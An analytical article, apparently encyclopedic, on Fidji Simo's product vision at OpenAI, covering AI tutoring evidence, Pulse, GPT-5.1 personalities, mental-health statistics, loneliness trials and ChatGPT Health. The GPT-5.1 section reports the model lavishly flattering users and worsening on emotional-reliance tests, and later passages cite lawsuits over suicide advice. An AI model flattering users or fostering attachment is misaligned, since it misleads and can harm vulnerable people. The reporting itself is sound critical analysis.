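# Fidji Simo's vision for OpenAI's consumer products: AI as empowerment

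## The July 2025 essay and its author

Fidji Simo is a French-American technology executive who ran the product and business side of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from August 2025. She went on medical leave in April 2026 and moved to a part-time advisory role that July. A few weeks before starting the job, Simo (2025) argued in *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* that AI could give everyone something similar to the tutors, coaches and assistants that wealthy people have always been able to hire. She called the result empowerment, meaning more ability to decide, to act and to shape one's own life.

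OpenAI began in 2015 as a research lab. Its stated mission is to make sure artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits everyone. ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language, came out in late 2022 and turned the lab into a consumer company. By mid-2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to a usage study by OpenAI.

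Simo grew up in Sète, in the south of France, was the first in her family to finish high school, and studied at the business school HEC Paris. After four years at eBay, she joined Facebook in 2011 and stayed for a decade, working on the News Feed, video and mobile advertising before becoming head of the Facebook app. In 2021 she became chief executive of Instacart, a grocery delivery company, and took it public two years later. She joined OpenAI's board in March 2024.

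Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced Simo's appointment as "CEO of Applications" in a note to staff that OpenAI (2025) published on 7 May. A leak had led him to announce it a few weeks earlier than planned. In it, he divided the company into research, computing power and Applications, which covers the teams that bring the research to the public. Fortune (2025) reported that the new division combined two existing groups. Altman remained chief executive, and Simo and the heads of research, computing and safety all reported to him. Simo would therefore run the products people saw and paid for, but not the teams that train the models and work on their safety.

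### The argument and its six keys

Simo argues that every major shift in technology can spread power or concentrate it, and that concentration usually favours people who already have money, credentials and connections. The outcome depends on how companies build and share the technology, so she says they should make six "keys" to opportunity widely available: knowledge, health, creative expression, economic freedom, time and support. If AI becomes accessible everywhere, affordable to everyone and easy to understand, she argues, more people will live better lives.

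The argument has a gap between its first step and the rest. A billion people can use a service that one company owns, prices and changes as it likes, so wide use can coexist with concentrated power. Simo does not discuss this, or name any of the deliberate choices she calls for, such as a price, a promise about the free version of ChatGPT or a way of measuring who benefits. That leaves her with a separate case for each key.

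Simo expects AI to compress thousands of hours of learning into explanations that fit the learner's level and pace. She thinks this personal tutor on every topic would close the gap between people with the resources to learn and everyone else.

The health case starts from Simo's own chronic illness. Although she could see some of the world's best doctors, she had to carry information between specialists who did not talk to one another. She hired a tutor from Stanford to teach her biology and genetics, and later founded a research institute. She writes that AI can spare other patients such measures by explaining lab results, translating jargon, offering second opinions and nudging people daily about sleep, food and exercise. This is probably her best example, because she was largely paying for explanations, which a chatbot can produce.

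The obstacle to creative expression is a lack of skill. Simo paints, but the pictures she imagines are more complex than the ones she can paint. With an image generator, she can revise a prompt until the picture matches what she imagined, and she says seeing it on a screen then helps her paint it.

Simo's most cheerful story is about economic freedom. Her nine-year-old daughter decided to become a party planner, built a working website in a weekend with AI tools and started taking "clients", with no parental help until she tried to order confetti cannons. The story illustrates how one person can now design, market and launch a product without knowing how to code. Simo also suggests using AI as a guide to budgeting, investing and debt. The website shows that coding is less of a barrier than it was, but it provides little evidence about the other barriers Simo lists, since a child of Instacart's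 chief executive already has access to capital and connections.

Her argument about time draws on Instacart. In 2012, she writes, paying someone to shop for groceries seemed a luxury for the very rich. Design, logistics and pricing made it routine, and the company's customers now resemble the US population. Agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, could do the same for researching purchases, planning holidays or booking a tutor. Her point is stronger than the analogy suggests, because Instacart still has to pay a person to shop, whereas the cost of an agent falls with the cost of computing.

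The last key, support, is the most ambitious. Simo credits much of her career to a business coach named Katia and jokes that everyone needs a "Katia in their pocket". She notes that people already turn to ChatGPT before hard conversations or while grieving, and that even people with a therapist or coach often see them for an hour a week or less. An AI coach, she writes, would be available all day, draw on a full understanding of the user's life and reveal subconscious patterns.

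### Do people learn twice as much from an AI tutor?

On knowledge, Simo makes the essay's boldest numerical claim, that learners get twice as much from AI tutors as from "human ones", with even bigger gains over a traditional classroom. The most likely source is a trial in Harvard's physics department, though it included no human tutors. OpenAI knew of the trial, since its February 2025 paper *Building an AI-Ready Workforce* cites it through the university's news site.

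The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the study's design. In autumn 2023 Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller enrolled 194 students from an introductory physics course, and each student had two lessons, one week apart. One was an "active learning" class, in which students work through problems together while an instructor gives feedback. The other was at home with a chatbot Kestin had built on OpenAI's GPT models. One group started with the class and the other with the chatbot, and everyone took short tests before and after each lesson.

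Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and the researchers put the learning gains from the AI lesson at about double those from the class. Both groups started from the same baseline, so a doubling implies a starting score of around 2.8 and gains of 1.6 and 0.8 points. In a later conference abstract, Miller and Kestin describe gains approaching one standard deviation, which is large by the standards of education research. But "twice as much" refers to improvement on a short test right after a single lesson, and the final scores were only a little over a fifth higher after the AI lesson.

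Simo wrote about tutors, and her argument is about them because they are what rich families buy. On a charitable reading, she was merely careless and meant human instructors by "human ones". The first half of her sentence would then be a fair summary of the trial, and the second half would follow if active learning beats ordinary lecturing, but neither would be about tutors.

Kestin's view is nearly the opposite of hers. He told The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit education newsroom, that people have context and judgment that let them guide a student better than an AI can. He thought the chatbot was best at introducing new material before class. The setup also differed from a student using ordinary ChatGPT alone, because his team gave the chatbot the correct solutions, instructed it to reveal one step at a time, and supervised the home sessions over Zoom.

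Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi have since run the comparison that Simo described. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports their trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and a person checked each of LearnLM's messages before it was sent. Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM then got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor and 56.2% for those with a hint. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors has an interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so there may be no real difference. The people checking LearnLM's messages also deserve some of the credit, because they edited or rewrote about a quarter of them, most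 often to adjust the pace before a pupil lost patience with being questioned.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) removed the supervisor and used a much larger sample. Its 2,383 participants took a practice section of the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, in summer 2026, then a second version after an hour of typed chat with an AI tutor, a video call with an expert human tutor, or videos unrelated to the test. AI tutoring beat the videos by about 6 percentage points, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors came out 0.58 points ahead of the AI tutors on average, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points in the humans' favour to 1.03 points in the AI's. The AI tutors would have needed a lead of six or seven points to have taught twice as much as the humans.

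So the claim of double the learning does not hold for GRE tutoring, at least with the models of mid-2026, which were much stronger than those of 2023. Equal learning is a better description, but the researchers established it only for the two sections combined and for the quantitative section, not for the verbal section alone. They tested people immediately, so nobody knows how much of the learning lasted, and they had no group that practised alone. The company Handshake AI paid for the work.

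The cost figures from the same trial are more striking than the scores. One small open model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the human tutors at under seven cents for the whole session, while Northcutt and colleagues priced a human tutor at $75 an hour. This is a better argument for Simo's position than the one she made, because her position only requires AI tutors to be about as good as human ones and cheap enough for anyone. On this evidence they can be, for this kind of material and for students who attend.

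OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports more modest results from a trial the company ran after the essay. The company offered ChatGPT's study mode, which guides learners through a problem, to some of the more than 300 college students in the trial, while the others used web search and YouTube. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but the difference in neuroscience was too small to distinguish from chance. This trial didn't include human tutors either.

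Cheap tutoring may not close the gap between rich and poor learners, because the rich can use it too. The gap narrows only if those who are behind use it more or gain more from it. OpenAI's February 2025 paper reported wide differences in use between US states, with California and New York near the top and Wyoming and West Virginia near the bottom, and warned that students who teach themselves AI end up with unequal access and knowledge. The same paper says the Harvard trial produced especially large improvements for students who knew less physics, but the Gazette article it links to reports no such breakdown.

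### The other figures

Simo also cites a 2024 OpenAI study in which 90% of users said ChatGPT helped them understand complex ideas more easily. That study has not been traced. OpenAI's February 2025 paper, which draws on a survey of 1,229 students, does not contain the figure. The figure may well be genuine, but it would be weak evidence for her point. People who find a product useless tend to stop using it, so a survey of users would mostly reach satisfied ones. Users can also feel they understand something without being able to pass a test on it.

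The claim that solo entrepreneurs with AI tools launched businesses 70% faster, which Simo attributes to a 2024 Shopify report, is also untraced. A September article by Shopify (2024) gives other kinds of figures, such as that half of its merchants planned to use AI to generate content. Simo has been on the board of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, since 2021, so she may have had a source that outsiders have not seen. Even if she did, people who adopt new tools early may launch businesses faster anyway. OpenAI was rightly cautious about a similar comparison in a later back-to-school report. OpenAI (2026) described a teacher whose students scored 23% above their school's average after practising arguments with AI, and immediately added that this did not establish that AI was the cause.

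Most of the remaining statistics describe the size of a problem: about $30,000 to start a small business, nearly nine in ten US adults who struggle with health information, and almost 20 hours of household work a week. They could all be accurate whether or not AI helps.

### Concessions, omissions and the first reactions

Simo says openly in the essay that companies will hire fewer people because existing teams will get more done in the same hours, and that some jobs will disappear entirely. She also says that many new jobs will appear and that workers will need training, but she does not say who should provide it or pay for it. She says that AI will not replace doctors, and that AI support should be for people who have no one to turn to, without replacing human relationships.

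The essay's omissions are larger problems. Simo never mentions that ChatGPT makes mistakes, including inventing facts, although she proposes it as a source of second opinions and a trusted financial guide. She doesn't discuss privacy either, though a coach that understands every aspect of someone's life has to collect an enormous amount of information about it. She also doesn't consider emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This matters for her sixth key, because the qualities she recommends in an AI coach, constant availability and freedom from judgement, might also lead a lonely person to stop looking for anyone else.

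Early coverage mostly repeated the essay's message. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's CEO of Applications pens intro missive* drew five takeaways from what the analyst firm called an optimistic vision, and eWeek presented the six keys as "life pillars". Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Exec Has a Grand Plan to Make AI for Everyone* was the most critical of these early pieces. It repeated the prediction that AI tutors would close the learning gap without examining it, but argued that promises to democratise a technology often end in premium subscriptions, and that the wealthy will pull further ahead if the best tools stay behind a paywall. ChatGPT at the time had a free version and plans at $20 and $200 a month, and Simo did not say in the essay which of these would include the pocket Katia.

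## August to December 2025: jobs, Pulse, personality and mental health

Simo spent her first months at OpenAI turning parts of the essay into products. The essay had left open who would train workers for the changes ahead. In the first announcement, *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, published on 4 September, Simo (2025) said that OpenAI would do some of the training.

### Ten million certificates

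Simo announced two programmes. The OpenAI Jobs Platform would use AI to match employers with people who know how to work with AI, with a separate track for local businesses and governments. OpenAI Certifications would verify candidates' skills for those employers, at levels from basic use at work to prompt engineering (writing instructions for a model). People would study for the certificate and earn it inside ChatGPT. She committed OpenAI to certifying 10 million Americans by 2030, with Walmart among the launch partners.

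That works out at about two million people a year, which looks feasible because the OpenAI Academy, a free learning site the company opened earlier in 2025, had already reached more than two million. But Simo admits that retraining programmes have a "mixed record" and haven't always led to better jobs or higher wages. She says OpenAI has studied what went wrong before and will build its courses around the skills employers need. She sets no target for jobs found or wages raised, so OpenAI could certify all 10 million people without improving their jobs or pay.

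Her evidence that AI skills raise pay is also thin. She cites studies in which workers with these skills earn more, but, as with the Shopify figure, early adopters might have earned more anyway. OpenAI also stands to gain, since it would supply the tool, the course, the certificate and the job board, and Simo mentions that most of the companies she talks to want employees who can use OpenAI's products. The training may still be good, but someone other than OpenAI should evaluate it.

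### Pulse and the rich person's assistant

Pulse, which OpenAI launched on 25 September, is a ChatGPT feature that prepares daily personal updates. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the system goes through a user's past chats, saved memories and feedback each night, researches whatever looks relevant, and presents the results the next day as a set of cards. If users connect Gmail and Google Calendar, Pulse might also draft a meeting agenda, suggest restaurants for a trip or remind them to buy a birthday present. They can rate each card or request topics for the next day. The cards disappear after a day unless the user saves them or asks a follow-up question.

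In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo presented Pulse as a practical application of her earlier essay's argument about time. She wrote that wealthy people have assistants who anticipate their needs, and called Pulse the "first step" towards giving everyone that kind of support. She said it had already found her emerging treatments for her health condition, new painting techniques and weekend events for her family.

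Her second argument in the same post is better. A chatbot only helps people who know what to ask it, so most users get a fraction of what the models can do. An assistant that offers help unprompted could be most useful to the people who know least about AI. The comparison with a rich person's assistant is less convincing, because Pulse at launch could suggest a dinner but couldn't shop for it, and a reminder leaves nearly all of the household work undone.

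Pulse also went first to people on Pro, the $200 plan. OpenAI said it wanted to learn from early use before extending the feature to the cheaper Plus plan and eventually to everyone, but gave no date for either. Cost was presumably another reason, since nightly research for hundreds of millions of people would take a great deal of computing power, though OpenAI didn't mention it in the announcement. Simo had stressed three weeks earlier that the vast majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and none of those users got Pulse at launch.

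In *ChatGPT develops a Pulse*, the technology newsletter Platformer raised a different worry, describing the feature as "a new feed to scroll" and asking whether that sounded familiar. Simo had worked on Facebook's News Feed. OpenAI anticipated the comparison and promised that Pulse was not meant to keep people scrolling. Each day's set ends with a message that there is nothing more until tomorrow. This is a real improvement on an endless feed, although OpenAI could remove the stopping point at any time. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed having a partner at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, still considered Pulse a notable step towards assistants that work continuously in the background.

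### The husband who always agrees

On 12 November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, an update to the model behind ChatGPT, with a choice of personalities. Simo explained why in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, arguing that one default manner no longer works for more than 800 million users. She wrote that some people want blunt, neutral answers, others want empathy and conversation, and most want both from a single assistant that adjusts its tone to the subject. Users could now pick a preset such as professional, friendly, candid, quirky or cynical, or write their own instructions, which GPT-5.1 would follow more reliably throughout a conversation.

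Simo treats memory as part of personality. ChatGPT feels attentive when it recalls something relevant, and many paying subscribers told OpenAI that better memory was among the most valuable parts of their subscription. Other people dislike memory so much that they turn it off and delete every chat.

She then argues against taking personalisation too far. If she could edit her husband's traits, she writes, she might think about making him always agree with her, but it is pretty clear why that would be a bad idea. She thinks AI should also challenge us, as the best people in our lives do. OpenAI therefore has to favour "long-term value over short-term satisfaction". It also has to watch for emotional reliance, though she says such cases are "extremely rare". The post improves on the July essay, which did not address this risk.

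Users can still instruct the model to agree with them as easily as to criticize them, and the new release follows both kinds of instruction more closely. Simo says OpenAI debates where to draw the line, but she does not say where it has drawn it, or how the company would notice that users were satisfied but worse off.

A month later, researchers from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute published a large test of that distinction, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, whose replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

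In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, a lead that shrank to four points by the twentieth. But people who talked to warm versions became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, increasingly so as the weeks passed, and were more interested in future AI companionship. Warmth did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. Giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference to most of these results, so tone seems to deserve more of OpenAI's attention than memory.

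The most awkward finding for OpenAI is that appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, close to the level that Kirk and colleagues measured in typical models released in 2025. They did not test ChatGPT's personality presets, but they mention menus of this kind and warn that the choice of personality is less superficial than it looks. Simo's example about her husband makes the right point, but a company that chooses its defaults based on users' first impressions would probably ignore it.

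### How rare is "extremely rare"?

The safety research Simo had in mind was almost certainly OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October. OpenAI searched conversations for signs of serious trouble and estimated the share of weekly users who showed them. The last column multiplies each share by 800 million.

| Possible sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | Number of people |
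|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

For attachment, the share is about one user in 670. Simo is right in the sense that a user picked at random is very unlikely to be one of them. But 800 million people were using the product she was responsible for, so that share is about 1.2 million people. She gave readers only the percentage, which is more reassuring than the count. The count matters more when a company decides how many clinicians to consult or how long to test a new model.

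The numbers could be too high or too low. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can make up much of the count. If its system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms, two thirds of the total in the attachment row. The system can also miss people, because it can only detect what they type. Someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it. The figures are weekly, so the number affected over a year could be much higher. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this, since many people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts would have had them anyway.

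The figures came from OpenAI, but a Fortune article, Paoli's *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products* (2025), attributed them to an audit of OpenAI by the medical journal BMJ, which had only reported them. The headline of the BMJ item, O'Dowd's *ChatGPT* (2025), credits "internal data", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also attributes the attachment figure to OpenAI.

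In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). By early November OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits, in which, according to Fortune, plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT for suicides and harmful delusions, even in people with no earlier mental health problems.

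Paoli's article was about an interview with Simo that WIRED published on 17 November. She said that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had not done well at anticipating the risks its products would create in society, and that at OpenAI "these risks are very real". She had made mental health one of her first two initiatives, along with the certification programme, because she saw as soon as she arrived that someone had to address it. OpenAI had since introduced parental controls for teenagers' accounts and was working on a way to predict users' ages.

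Simo deserves credit for the admission about her old employer, but her description of OpenAI is less flattering than she seems to intend. She told WIRED that new behaviours emerge every week with the features OpenAI launches, and that her teams try to catch as many as they can and then refine the models. She is describing a company that finds risks after launch rather than anticipating them, though that may be the best anyone can do with a technology this new.

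### Too much flattery, or too many safeguards?

Critics of GPT-5.1 made opposite complaints. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter about AI, thought the model was too eager to please. He titled his review *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*. "Glazes" is slang for "flatters lavishly".

Mowshowitz's main example came from OpenAI's own announcement, which presumably included it because OpenAI liked the response. A user who has spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5.1 replies that people barely notice such things, which Mowshowitz thought was fine. It adds that most people would have crumbled in the user's place, and that small mishaps make a person more likeable. He called these additions "outright problematic" and noted that the other models he compared offered only the reassurance.

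Several of his readers also reported getting gushing praise for ordinary questions, though another found that GPT-5.1 finally followed an instruction to push back. So people who know how to ask for candour can get it, but those who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to ask.

Mowshowitz also reported that GPT-5.1 had got worse on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the safety document for the release, confirms this for GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster of the two models. OpenAI tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations and counts the share of acceptable responses. On mental health, the August version of the fast model scored 25%, the October version 94% and GPT-5.1 Instant 88%. On emotional reliance, the scores were 69%, 99% and 95%. The failure rate on emotional reliance roughly quadrupled,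 from 1.4% in October to 5.5% in November, but stayed far below August's 31%.

Those failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, which are much easier. In early measurements from real use, results also appeared worse on emotional reliance and slightly better on mental health, but statistical confidence was low for both. The slower model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, did much better than its predecessor on the mental health test. OpenAI said it was investigating and would update its safeguards where needed. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the document gives almost no detail about what the tests contain, which makes the size of the problem hard for outsiders to judge.

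Even so, the timing is bad for Simo. On the day she wrote that OpenAI had to be vigilant about attachment, the company released a warmer model that handled attachment worse than the one before. OpenAI doesn't say the warmth caused this, but Kirk's results make it reasonable to suspect that it did.

Many users thought OpenAI was already too vigilant. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* noted that people had openly rebelled when the company changed ChatGPT's personality. One reader who replied to Simo's post called ChatGPT "the Hobbes to my Calvin", after the comic-strip boy and his tiger. She wrote that it had helped her through the aftermath of psychological abuse, and that having it there at three in the morning gave her more patience with the people in her life. She said OpenAI's safety system, which moves sensitive conversations to other models, kept getting in the way,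 and that careless companies would meet this need if careful ones refused to.

Another reader rejected the husband comparison altogether, arguing that people should push back but a tool should be consistent. This reader said that pushback from a model easily becomes paternalism when someone is trying to get work done.

According to Mowshowitz's summary of a question session on Reddit, OpenAI agreed that harmless conversations triggered its safeguards too often, but said it preferred that to missing dangerous ones. It would not keep GPT-4o, an older model that many users loved, in its original form because it considered the psychological risk too high. Mowshowitz agreed with that decision. The reader's story is a good reason to make the safeguards more accurate, since she describes real help and a real drawback. It is weaker evidence on whether to have them, because people harmed by attachment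 are less likely to leave a positive comment under an executive's post.

### Does ChatGPT make people lonelier?

OpenAI and researchers at the MIT Media Lab had run a trial on this question before Simo wrote her essay. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

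People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they started. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. The researchers did control the type of conversation, and personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than open-ended ones. The voices looked better than text at low levels of use but lost that advantage at high levels. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than they would be without it.

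Two trials from 2026 had better comparisons. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes one by the university's psychologists. For two weeks, 296 first-year students either texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a bot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The bot expressed more empathy than the humans and improved students' mood, but it was no better than the diary at easing loneliness. The researchers point out that students are surrounded by potential friends, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older people.

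In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked ChatGPT and other AI assistants in the browsers of 625 American ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was still present two weeks after the block ended. General wellbeing and mood did not change.

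One reason for caution is that everyone in the trial had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. Another is that about a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with a seventh of the two-week group, though Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the missing answers.

Surprisingly, 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. When they lost it, some asked relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas. OpenAI's attachment figure would not reflect an effect like this, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe shows no sign of being attached to it. The effect also complicates Simo's argument about time, because she treats errands only as lost time, when some are also a reason to talk to someone.

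## January to March 2026: the personal super-assistant, health and advertising

Simo planned for ChatGPT to take on more of those errands in 2026. She wanted to turn it into a personal super-assistant that would know a user's goals, remember context and act without being asked.

### From chatbot to super-assistant

OpenAI had this idea before Simo ran its products. Open's *Transforming ChatGPT* quotes an internal strategy document, disclosed during the US antitrust case against Google, in which OpenAI planned a "super-assistant" that would help with any task and become "your interface to the internet". Simo added the argument about fairness, that everyone should have the help that wealthy people buy. She repeated it in an interview on 11 December, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Fidji Simo on GPT-5.2* (2025), this time citing travel agents, personal shoppers and financial advisers. She thought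 that the models were ready but that ChatGPT was still too cut off from travel sites, health devices and other outside services.

In January, Simo turned this into a plan in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. The capability gap, which she also calls capability overhang, is the difference between what AI models can do and what most people use them for.

The parts of her plan depend on each other. With memory, someone who wants to lower their cholesterol doesn't have to repeat the goal, or their dislike of fish, in every chat. Connected apps supply the latest blood test and order the groceries, which an unconnected chatbot could only recommend. Pulse sends a reminder when the next test is due. Simo imagines a team of such helpers for every part of life, with the super-assistant coordinating them. Mistakes would also do more harm, because an assistant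 that misremembers an allergy might order the wrong food every week instead of just giving a bad answer, as a chatbot would.

Simo writes that "raw intelligence won't be enough" to empower people. Her earlier point about Pulse, that many users don't know what to ask, supports this. Her aim of making ChatGPT "indispensable" is harder to reconcile with empowerment, because people can depend on an assistant that makes all their decisions as well as on something that makes them more capable, such as reading glasses. Simo doesn't say how OpenAI would tell the difference.

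Her product goals show a similar tension. She says ChatGPT should deliver the most value and "explicitly" need not be the app people spend the most time on, yet she wants them to come every day to a model they "love to talk to". Both are possible, since people can enjoy talking to a good doctor and still leave after ten minutes. But OpenAI can count visits and minutes automatically, while value is hard to measure, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues people found warm models more engaging but were no better off. One reader of the post asked OpenAI to relax its policy on emotional connection because ChatGPT worked best as a "silicon-souled BFF". The same reader credited an older model with helping them open up to friends again, so even this attachment is not clearly a failure.

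The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* interpreted the post, along with similar comments by Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, as the industry blaming users rather than models. That is a little unfair to Simo, who wants OpenAI to close the gap with better products and never tells users to try harder. But she ignores another explanation for the gap, that people tried the models on harder tasks and found them unreliable. A second reader asked ChatGPT to compile notes for a novel, and it turned a war-weary population into one throwing parades.

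### ChatGPT Health and the antibiotic

Simo's best example of a useful assistant comes from her own hospital stay. In *ChatGPT Health and what AI can do for a broken system*, published on 7 January, she described being hospitalized a year earlier for a kidney stone and developing an infection. A resident prescribed the usual antibiotic. Simo had already uploaded many of her records to ChatGPT, so she asked it about the drug before letting the nurse administer it. ChatGPT warned that the antibiotic could reactivate a serious infection from a couple of years before. The resident was relieved, and explained that she had about five minutes per patient and that the records did not make such risks clear.

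Simo finds four faults in US healthcare, and the story illustrates the first two. Doctors have too little time, and care is fragmented. She has seen more than 20 specialists, each looking at a few symptoms of one disease, whereas AI can read a long history as a whole. The third fault is that care is expensive and hard to get, and she thinks AI can help when seeing a doctor isn't feasible. The fourth is that people get care only after they become sick, which she hopes the daily nudges described in her July essay will change.

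She notes that seven in ten US health conversations in ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours. This is weaker evidence about access than it seems, because about 64% of waking hours fall outside clinic hours anyway if clinics open for 40 hours a week and people are awake for 112.

ChatGPT Health is a separate space within ChatGPT for health conversations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users can connect US medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, and turn meal plans into shopping lists through Instacart, Simo's former company. More than 260 physicians had helped OpenAI judge the models' answers over two years. OpenAI opened a waiting list that excluded people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Elsewhere, people on the free plan were eligible from the start, unlike with Pulse.

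OpenAI also says that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Simo's story is about a treatment decision, and in the same post she praises AI for helping patients reach "diagnoses and treatments after years of dead-ends". The disclaimer therefore excludes some of the uses that make the product attractive.

The story shows that ChatGPT can catch a danger that a hospital missed, since a doctor confirmed it. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how often ChatGPT misses a danger or scares someone away from a drug they need. Simo was also an unusually well-prepared patient, with years of experience, her records at hand and the right question to ask.

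### Do chatbots help people make medical decisions?

The closest controlled test of Simo's story is an experiment at a large public hospital in China, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Across more than 10,000 outpatient visits, the researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of liability, because a company risks more by recommending a harmful drug than an unnecessary test. A chatbot's warning about an antibiotic is therefore usually weak evidence of danger, although the warning Simo received was specific enough for her doctor to check.

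Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and the share with diagnostic tests rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Chen and colleagues saw no sign of worse health in the short term. Patients with access were less satisfied and less willing to follow medical advice, while doctors found them clearer about their symptoms. This looks like a shift of power towards patients, but nobody knows whether it made them healthier, because some of the prescriptions that doctors didn't write may have been necessary.

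A trial led by the University of Oxford came close to measuring Simo's capability gap directly. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes as state of the art in late 2024, when the trial took place. The others used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the chatbots alone, given the full scenario, identified 95% of the conditions and chose the right action 56% of the time. People using the same chatbots identified 34% of the conditions and chose the right action 44% of the time.

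The people without chatbots did better at diagnosis, at just over 40%, and no worse at choosing what to do. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the failures partly to users, who often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, and partly to answers that mixed good and bad advice. Wording also mattered. Science News describes two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One told GPT-4o they had suddenly developed the worst headache ever, and it advised them to seek immediate care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room.

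The results support Simo's view that intelligence alone isn't enough. They also suggest that giving everyone a knowledgeable chatbot can leave them no better off than a search engine would. The participants were acting out scenarios rather than dealing with their own health concerns, and the models are now two years old. Newer models may generate better questions, and connected records could supply facts that patients leave out.

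Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the new product in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative offered reassurance, and collected 960 answers about how urgently to seek care. In 33 of 64 answers to clear emergencies, or 52%, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going straight to an emergency department.

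That figure is based on two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency.

The same test offers mixed support for connecting medical records. Lab results and other measurements raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, but they did not help in the emergencies. In one case, a suicidal patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed its crisis-line banner in all 16 answers without test results, but in none of the 16 answers with normal results. This seems a more serious fault than the 52%, because the normal blood tests were irrelevant to the danger.

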